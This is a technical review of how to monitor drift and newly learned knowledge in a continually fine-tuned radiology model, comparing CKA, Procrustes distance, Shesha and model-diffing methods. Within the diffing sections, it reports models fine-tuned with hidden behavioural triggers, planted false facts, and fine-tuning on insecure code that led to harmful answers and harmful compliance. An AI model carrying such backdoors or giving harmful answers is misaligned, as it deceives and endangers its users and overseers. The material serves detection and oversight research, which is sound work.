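Comparing drift between models is also risky. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite images and used CKA to compare the activations with those for the clean images. CKA averaged about 0.82 for eight encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for seven trained on ordinary photographs. The specialised encoders' activations moved less, but these encoders lost just as much information about the task and made more than twice as many confident errors on images whose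 activations had moved a long way. Lehmann and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the weights frozen, so they did not compare snapshots of a model. But their results suggest that a specialised model's activations can be steady for reasons unrelated to how well the model still works.

### Shesha and the geometric canary

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on whether drift can give early warning of damage. It compares CKA and Procrustes distance with a measure called Shesha. An earlier paper, *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), describes the same experiments in more detail.

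Shesha was originally a measure of a single representation. It splits a layer's units into two random halves, computes the distance between every pair of inputs using each half separately, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The score is the average over 30 splits. A high score means the two halves arrange the inputs in much the same way.

For drift, however, Raju uses a different formula:

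$$\text{Shesha drift}=1-\rho_s(D_X,D_Y).$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ list the distances between all pairs of probe inputs in the earlier and later model, and $\rho_s$ is the Spearman rank correlation. Each distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two activation vectors. Like CKA, the formula compares two models. It doesn't split the units.

The first experiment used 23 pairs of language models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Most pairs consisted of a *base* model, trained only to predict text, and a version its developers further trained to follow instructions. Raju ran 200 short prompts through both models in each pair and compared their final layers. Average drift was 25.1% by Shesha, 15.0% by Procrustes distance and about 12.8% by CKA. For Llama models, it was 34.0% by Shesha and 6.5% by CKA. Raju takes this gap as evidence that CKA misses much of the change.

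A measure that gives higher readings isn't necessarily more sensitive, because its noise floor may also be higher. One of the 23 pairs happens to allow a rough estimate of that floor. It compares the base model Pythia-1B with another base model trained on the same text with duplicates removed, and neither had been trained to follow instructions. Drift was 10.6% by Shesha and 3.5% by CKA. The average for all 23 pairs is 2.4 times that level by Shesha and 3.7 times by CKA, so on this comparison the drift measured by CKA is easier to distinguish from the background. A single pair is far too little to settle the matter, but it shows why the ratio of two measures' raw readings can't be used to judge which one detects change better.

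Raju also did not test what the instruction-tuned models had gained or lost. The 34% for Llama could reflect new skills, lost skills or the same information in another form.

### Noise and random adapters

The next experiments measured performance as well as drift. Raju added random noise to the weights of 26 models that turn sentences into vectors, at 51 levels from zero to half the standard deviation of each group of weights. At each level, a newly trained classifier labelled 800 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives averages over the models.

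| Noise level | Procrustes drift | CKA drift | Shesha drift | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.115 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.394 | 0.271 | 0.329 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.716 | 0.772 | 0.813 | 22.5 |

The rank correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 when drift was measured with Shesha, 0.937 with CKA and 0.935 with Procrustes distance. On 15 ordinary language models, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903 respectively. No measure was clearly better at predicting lost accuracy.

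The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Raju increased the noise step by step, and both drift and damage rise with noise, so almost any measure of change would have correlated with damage. Ding and colleagues deleted components from BERT, which was an easy test for the same reason.

Drift predicted lost accuracy less well for random adapters than for noise. Raju inserted low-rank adapters into the language models without training them, which changed the weights in a random but structured way. Raju's earlier paper reports a correlation between drift and lost accuracy of only 0.67 to 0.68 for this test. *The Geometric Canary* omits that figure and presents the correlations above 0.9 as covering noise, adapters and lower numerical precision together, although the earlier paper gives them for noise alone. The adapter figure is probably more relevant to the hospitals, because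 monthly updates are more likely to resemble adapters than uniform noise, although the adapters Raju tested held random values rather than anything learned in training.

### Testing the case against Procrustes distance

Raju recommends Shesha partly because Procrustes distance caused many more false alarms than Shesha in the adapter test. A false alarm was a drift above 0.05 in a model that had lost less than one point of accuracy. The paper's text gives false-alarm rates of 44% for Procrustes distance and 7.3% for Shesha, but one of its figures gives 38.7% and 6.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though both pairs would fit 48 and 8 false alarms, out of 109 cases in the text and 124 in the figure. CKA had the same rate as Shesha in the text, so this result gives no reason to prefer Shesha to CKA.

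The difference from Procrustes distance may be mostly due to how the measures are scaled. In the noise table, doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the Procrustes distance but more than quadruples CKA drift and Shesha drift. Raju therefore seems to have used an ordinary distance rather than the squared distance defined earlier. An ordinary distance grows in proportion to a small change, whereas CKA drift and Shesha drift grow roughly with its square, so a much smaller change would push Raju's Procrustes distance past the 0.05 threshold used for all three measures.

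Squaring the Procrustes readings keeps the cases in the same order but greatly changes when an alarm is triggered. The average reading would pass 0.05 at a noise level of about 0.15 instead of 0.04, which is a higher level than for Shesha or CKA. In the adapter test, the smallest change produced a Procrustes drift of 1.50% and a Shesha drift of 0.04%, which Raju describes as a 37-fold inflation. The squared Procrustes drift is about 0.02%, below the Shesha reading.

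Raju also compared the measures without relying on a shared threshold. Over all possible thresholds, the area under the curve was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA, where 1 is perfect. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, Shesha caught 90.2% of the damaged models and Procrustes distance caught 85.4%. Fifteen models with 11 adapter settings each make 165 cases. If 124 of those were stable, 41 were damaged, and Shesha caught 37 of them while Procrustes distance caught 35.

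The evidence that Shesha gives earlier warning than CKA is similarly slight. Shesha passed 0.05 before CKA in 19 of the 26 sentence models and at the same noise level in the other seven, but the average noise levels were close, at 0.123 for Shesha and 0.136 for CKA. On the ordinary language models, CKA was marginally earlier, at 0.117 against 0.120. Early alarms also count differently across experiments. At a noise level of 0.10, where the average Shesha reading first passes the threshold, the sentence models had lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. An alarm at that level counts as an early warning here, but would count as a false alarm under the rule for the adapter test.

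### What rotation can't explain

According to *The Geometric Canary*, Shesha detects changes that CKA misses because Shesha is sensitive to rotation. The original measure is, since a rotation mixes the units and so changes what each half contains, but Shesha drift is not. Its distances depend only on the angles between activation vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. The earlier paper's appendix contains a similar mistake, attributing the false alarms to Procrustes distance responding to rotations and translations, although the main text correctly says that rotations don't affect Procrustes distance.

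In the introduction's toy example, with four images and three units, Shesha drift is 0 for the quarter-turn, for doubling all activations and for doubling only the second unit's activations. It is 1.00 when the third unit becomes active and separates the first two images from the others. In this example, Shesha drift is the only measure that responds solely to the change that adds information. However, the example favours Shesha drift because each image originally activates a single unit, so stretching one unit changes no angles. In a real layer, most inputs activate many units at once, and uneven stretching would also raise Shesha drift.

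Two other properties could explain the high readings for language models. First, ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. If three pairs of reports have distances of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and these become 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, their rank correlation falls from 1 to −1, although no distance has changed by more than 0.02. Second, Raju's formula doesn't centre the activations. If training adds the same vector to every input's activations, the angles change, but CKA and normalised Procrustes distance don't. Neither paper tests these explanations.

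### The missing sign

When the third unit in the toy example becomes inactive again, Shesha drift is also 1.00, so it can't distinguish a gain from a loss, and neither can CKA or Procrustes distance.

The experiments with noise and with CLIP avoid this problem because almost all the change in performance was in one direction. Random noise damages a model without teaching it anything. Narrow fine-tuning taught CLIP its task but left its general ability the same or worse. When only the amount of lost ability varies, a measure of total change also measures that loss. In a model that keeps learning in use, gains and losses both vary, and both add to the drift.

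An operator who sees only a drift reading cannot tell whether a model was damaged or deliberately trained. Shesha drift was 33% in the sentence models after noise had lowered their accuracy by 5 points, and it was also 33% between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, whose developers were trying to make the model more useful. The two readings aren't strictly comparable, because the models and probe sentences differ. A measure can also do well in Ding and colleagues' test without separating improvement from decline, because the test uses only the absolute difference in performance.

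A measure that can rise or fall helps only if its direction shows whether the model has gained or lost ability. Xia originally expected to track forgetting by whether the model's attention became more concentrated on a few parts of each image, but the direction of that change depended mostly on the task. Attention usually spread out for satellite images and textures, where the evidence covers the whole picture, and became more concentrated for pets and traffic signs. For the two satellite models in the table above, attention changed by almost the same amount (0.99% and 0.98%), although one had kept 41% of its zero-shot accuracy and the other 86%. The original Shesha score of each snapshot could also rise or fall, but it measures how consistently the units arrange the inputs, not how much the model knows.

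Operators should therefore interpret a large reading partly according to where the model came from. If the hospitals had adapted a general-purpose model, months of training on radiology could well have made it narrower, as supervised training apparently did to the language models in *RL's Razor*. Evaluators prompted by a drift bound would then look for new knowledge in a model that had mostly lost some. The hospitals' actual model started with little outside radiology to lose, so the CLIP result is a poor guide to it. A large drift in that model could mean that it has forgotten some radiology or learned some pharmacology, and the size of the drift would not show which.

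## Finding out what a model has newly learned

Suppose the radiology model's drift rises sharply in September. The hospitals want to know what changed, but a similarity score gives only the size of the change. *Model diffing* compares two models piece by piece to find what only one of them has, or what both have but use differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, contrasts model diffing with measures of overall similarity such as CKA and SVCCA.

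The pieces are usually *features*, which are directions in the activations that each represent one thing, such as drug doses. Researchers look for directions because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, like the one used to track a model through reinforcement learning, build a dictionary of these directions for one model.

### One dictionary for two snapshots

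A *crosscoder* builds a single dictionary for two models. Both models receive the same input, and the crosscoder combines their activation vectors, $x$ from March and $y$ from September, into one short list of active features with strengths $f_i$. It then has to rebuild both vectors from that list:

$$x\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{Mar}},\qquad y\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{Sep}}.$$

Each feature has one strength but two directions, one per model. If a feature helps to rebuild only September's activations, training shrinks its March direction to almost nothing. The lengths of the two directions therefore sort the features:

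$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{Sep}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{Mar}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{Sep}}\rVert}.$$

If the March and September directions for fluid around the lungs have lengths of 0.9 and 1.1, the ratio is 0.55 and the feature is shared. If the lengths for drug doses are 0.05 and 0.95, the ratio is 0.95 and that feature looks new. A feature that the model had lost would have a ratio close to 0. Unlike CKA or Procrustes distance, the ratio distinguishes gains from losses.

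In practice, crosscoders tend to miss features exclusive to one model, because training favours shared features, which reduce the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama and Qwen, two language models from different developers. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average ratio of only 0.89 in Llama's favour. The researchers therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that a feature in Llama's part can't help rebuild Qwen's activations.

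One test used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The crosscoder with reserved features found more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. On real models, it found several separate features for pro-government positions on China in Qwen, where the standard crosscoder found a single broad feature. Strengthening or weakening such a feature changed Qwen's answers as expected.

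Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept the extra false positives, because missing a real difference is worse. But two snapshots of one model differ much less than Llama and Qwen do. If the hospitals reserved 5% of the dictionary for September, the crosscoder would probably fill that part even if the model had learned nothing new that month.

Re-encoding can also produce false positives. If an old feature's direction turns during training, a crosscoder could in principle record one feature with two directions. But Barez and colleagues warn that these methods can't yet tell a turned feature from a new one, so they recommend treating every feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. Reparameterisation is therefore a problem for these methods, whereas CKA ignores it when it is a pure rotation.

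The choice of text also causes difficulty, because a report full of drug doses produces unusual activations in any model, including March's. Barez and colleagues describe a design that separates the effect of the text from the effect of training. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the old model, then continue training it in stages on the old model with the new text, the new model with the old text, and the new model with the new text. The features likely to come from training are those that appear only in the last combination. The hospitals could do this, because they have both the snapshots and the reports.

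### Predicting side effects from general text

Outside auditors often don't have the training data. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a crosscoder can find side effects of training without that data. The method, MNEME, runs about 200 million tokens of general text or chatbot conversations through the old and new models and trains a crosscoder with roughly 100,000 features on the activations at layer 14. It then estimates how strongly each feature contributes in each model. For each feature, a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most, writes a description, and shortens it to a subject label such as "religion".

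The first test used *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, here about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of related subjects. Kassem and colleagues measured which subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models had become worse at, and compared them with MNEME's labels. The labels were between 92% and 98% accurate for three models, compared with 47% for random guesses, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95%.

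The other tests covered side effects of fine-tuning. In one, training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The table compares MNEME's accuracy with that of GPT-4o, a general language model that predicted the side effects from the subject of the training.

| Side effect | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects damaged by training on insecure code | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
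| Harmful behaviour after training on insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Harmful compliance after ten examples of obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Harmful compliance after ordinary instruction training | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The paper's introduction gives lower figures, 50% for harmful behaviour after insecure code and 85% for benign fine-tuning. Despite the accuracy in the first row, recall was only 63%, so MNEME missed more than a third of the damaged subjects. In the second and third rows, precision was 100% and accuracy equalled recall. That can happen only if every case in the test was a real side effect, so these two tests could not measure false alarms, and a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

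None of the tests involved knowledge that a model had gained. Kassem and colleagues also say that general text is a poor guide to rare or subtle capabilities and may miss changes in narrow, specialised fields. This is a serious weakness for the hospitals, because a crosscoder can't learn a feature for knowledge that none of its inputs involve, and general text contains nothing about the hospitals' computer network.

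The paper mentions including more text on the rare subject as one remedy. The hospitals could add that month's reports, which must contain whatever the model newly learned from them. A partial check by Kassem and colleagues supports this. When they ran fine-tuning data through a trained crosscoder, only 40% of the most active features closely matched those MNEME had described from general text.

### Reading the average difference

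Minder and colleagues developed a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. It runs ordinary text, unrelated to the new training, through both models and averages the change in activations over the first few tokens:

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i).$$

CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance discard exactly this quantity when they centre the tables.

To interpret $\bar\delta$, the method treats it as an activation vector from the last layer and applies the model's output layer to it, which produces a ranked list of words. If the list began with "mg", "dose" and "tablet", the hospitals would know to check what the model had learned about medication. The method also adds $\bar\delta$ to the model's activations and has the model generate text. A language model then uses the word lists and this text to guess what the training was about.

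Minder and colleagues tested the method on models with narrow training, such as false facts planted through artificial documents, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). Petrowitsch and colleagues then compared it with methods that use weights or output probabilities. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to behave differently when its prompt contained a hidden trigger, and scored each method by how high a word for the hidden behaviour ranked in its lists. This scoring requires knowing the word in advance, so it can be used to compare methods but not as a detector.

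The best method ranked words using the main directions of change in the weights, after correcting for the average effect of the later layers. Its top ten words included a suitable one in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing activations or outputs worked only when the change had some effect on how the model processed ordinary text, and no method succeeded in every case.

The study's controls may be its most useful part for the hospitals. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained more models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in these controls, so they came from exposure to the prompts rather than the hidden behaviour. The hospitals should likewise discount any new feature or word that also appears in a copy of the radiology model trained only on ordinary reports.

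An average has another drawback for monthly updates. The models in these tests had learned one narrow thing, whereas a month of reports is mostly radiology. If only a few reports contain pharmacology, $\bar\delta$ will probably reflect radiology.

### Comparing what the models write

The hospitals could also ignore the activations and have a general language model compare the two snapshots' answers. For *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables". A language model judge checked each hypothesis on 500 further prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts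 on which the behaviour appeared, and *accuracy* is how often it appeared more strongly in the model named in the hypothesis.

This method did about as well as one that analyses the answers with a sparse autoencoder, and its hypotheses were easier to use. When two versions of Google's Gemini were compared, the language-model method found more tables, while the autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Both methods use only what the models write, and Kempf and colleagues did not compare them with crosscoders or activation differences, so their result doesn't show that analysing answers can replace examining the model's internals.

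Some differences also rarely appear in answers. One of the models had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but neither method found this because few of the prompts were likely to bring it out. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). A radiology model that had memorised server names would be even less likely to mention them when describing a chest radiograph.

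### Where the change is and where it matters

Examining every layer takes a lot of resources, so the hospitals might want to examine only those that changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, show why this could fail. They fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task. They compared how much each layer had changed with how much the fine-tuned model relied on it.

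To measure reliance, they gave the model a normal input and a corrupted one, for example a film review with the emotional words hidden. Let $L$ be the model's preference for the right answer over the strongest wrong one, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the activations that reach one component from the normal and corrupted inputs when only one connection carries the corruption. The importance of that connection is approximately

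$$S=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle\nabla_a L,\;a-a'\rangle\,\bigr|.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a L$ measures how a small change in $a$ affects the preference, and multiplying it by the actual change estimates the total effect. Because this is an approximation, Li and colleagues checked it by replacing activations directly. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring connections lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random ones.

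The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers that had changed most. The largest changes, as measured by CKA, were in roughly the last tenth of the network. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak.

In the French medical encoder, by contrast, the layers whose drift exceeded the noise floor were the ones that had to change for the model to improve. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers during training, which tests where learning has to happen. The scores from Li and colleagues show which connections the finished model uses, including useful ones it had before fine-tuning. Their comparison also uses raw change, without a seed control. The hospitals could use drift above the floor to decide which layers to examine first,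 but they would need an intervention to show that a layer matters for a particular ability.

### Sounding knowledgeable and being knowledgeable

The methods described so far suggest what a model may have learned. Checking this requires asking the model questions with known answers, because other signs of learning can level off too early.

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight general language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical text and saved 18 snapshots of each. They blended each snapshot's weights with those of its original model to preserve the original's ability to follow instructions. They then tested each blended model on multiple-choice medical questions and had a language model judge whether its answers to 216 open prompts were better than the original's.

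A third measure compared how often the snapshot and the original used each token in their answers. This is a kind of drift, computed from outputs instead of activations. For each measure, the researchers fitted a curve that rises and levels off, and calculated how much training text it took to reach 90% of the total change.

| Measure | Median training text needed | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
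| Judge's preference | 1.7 billion tokens | 8 of 8 |
| Change in the tokens used | 1.9 billion tokens | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion tokens | 6 of 8 |

According to the curves, a hypothetical model with the median values for both preference and accuracy would have made 90% of its gain in preference after 1.7 billion tokens, but only about 67% of its gain in knowledge. The models learned medical style before medical knowledge, as ratings of the answers' clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early while ratings of factual accuracy kept improving.

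The difference in timing is uncertain. Preference levelled off before knowledge in five of the six models with usable curves for both, but the estimates for individual models are imprecise and the overall difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.06$). All the questions were about the field the models were being trained in, so the result concerns how to measure knowledge, not how broad it is.

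Still, the same thing could happen with a new subject. A language model that compared the radiology model's answers might detect a change when they began to sound like a pharmacist's, but no further change as the radiology model went on to learn the doses. Questions about doses would be more likely to detect this later learning.

### A monitoring procedure for the hospitals

Results from the less demanding methods can be used to decide when to run the more demanding ones. The combination below is a proposal whose parts researchers have tested separately.

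In March, before the updates begin, the hospitals choose three probe sets of several thousand inputs each and keep them out of all training. One contains radiographs and radiology reports. The second covers adjacent fields such as pharmacology, pathology and surgery. The third covers unrelated subjects such as law, cookery and computer networks. The hospitals also write multiple-choice questions on the adjacent and unrelated subjects.

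Each month they need a noise floor. For September, they start from the August snapshot and train four control copies for the same number of steps as the real update, each with a different seed and a different sample of older, ordinary reports. If $C_1,\dots,C_4$ are the activations of the control copies at one layer, $Y$ those of the real September snapshot, and $d$ the chosen measure of drift, the ratio is

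$$r=\frac{\text{average of } d(Y,C_i)\text{ over the four copies}}{\text{average of } d(C_i,C_j)\text{ over the six pairs of copies}}.$$

Comparing the model with the control copies removes the drift that another month of ordinary training would have caused. A check that needs less compute is to split the probe set into random halves and compute drift on each. This shows how much the score depends on the choice of probes, but it doesn't account for the randomness of training, so it can't replace the control copies.

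The hospitals then combine the results from the layers and probe sets into one score and raise an alarm if September is further from the other four models than any control copy is. If September's reports were ordinary too, each of the five models would be equally likely to be the furthest, so the alarm would go off by chance one month in five. Reducing this to one month in twenty would take 19 control copies. Since an alarm only leads to further tests, one in five may be acceptable. Every few months, the hospitals should repeat the comparison with March, using control copies trained for the whole period, because small monthly changes can add up.

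After an alarm, the hospitals train a crosscoder on general text and September's reports. They discard any new features that also appear when they compare the August model with a control copy. The remaining features and the reports suggest subjects for additional questions.

The March snapshot, a control copy and the September snapshot then answer the same questions. The radiology model may never have seen a multiple-choice question, so the hospitals can take the option it gives the highest probability as its answer. On 200 questions with four options, a model that guesses gets about 50 right, give or take 6. If pharmacology were the only subject tested, a score of 66 would be hard to explain by luck. With 20 subjects, a model that guesses would reach 60 in about one of them, so the hospitals should confirm any high score with new questions.

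Drift can fail to reveal new knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues' model memorised 10,000 facts about random identifiers with no more drift than learning the question format would cause. The hospitals should therefore ask the fixed set of questions every month, even when drift is low, and use drift only to decide when to ask additional ones.

| Step | Existing evidence | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
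| Three probe sets | Liu and colleagues found smaller differences in drift when they used general web text to compare models that had learned code | The division into three and the choice of subjects |
| Control copies | A seed control separated useful drift from chance in the French medical encoder | Training controls on ordinary reports every month |
| Drift as an alarm | CKA ranked fine-tuned versions of CLIP by how much ability they had lost | Using it to detect gained knowledge |
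| Feature comparison | Kassem and colleagues predicted damaged subjects, and Jiralerspong and Bricken found differences between unrelated models | Finding new knowledge in successive snapshots of a specialised model |
| Knowledge questions | Doll and colleagues recorded gains in knowledge after other measures had levelled off | Choosing subjects from new features and recent reports |

Suppose the alarm goes off in September, the crosscoder finds a new feature for drug doses, and the model answers 66 of the 200 pharmacology questions correctly, compared with 51 for the control copy. If a second set of questions gives a similar result, the hospitals should conclude that the model's knowledge has widened and ask evaluators to test what it can do with pharmacology. If instead the pharmacology score hasn't changed but accuracy on children's scans has fallen, the model has more likely forgotten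 some radiology.

The hardest case to interpret is when a convincing new feature appears but the model answers the questions no better. The model may be representing an old feature in a new direction, or it may hold information that it can't yet use in an answer. A linear probe trained to pick out reports with excessive doses could help distinguish these explanations. If the probe works much better on September's activations than on March's or the control copy's, the hospitals should treat the subject as new even though the model can't yet answer questions about it.
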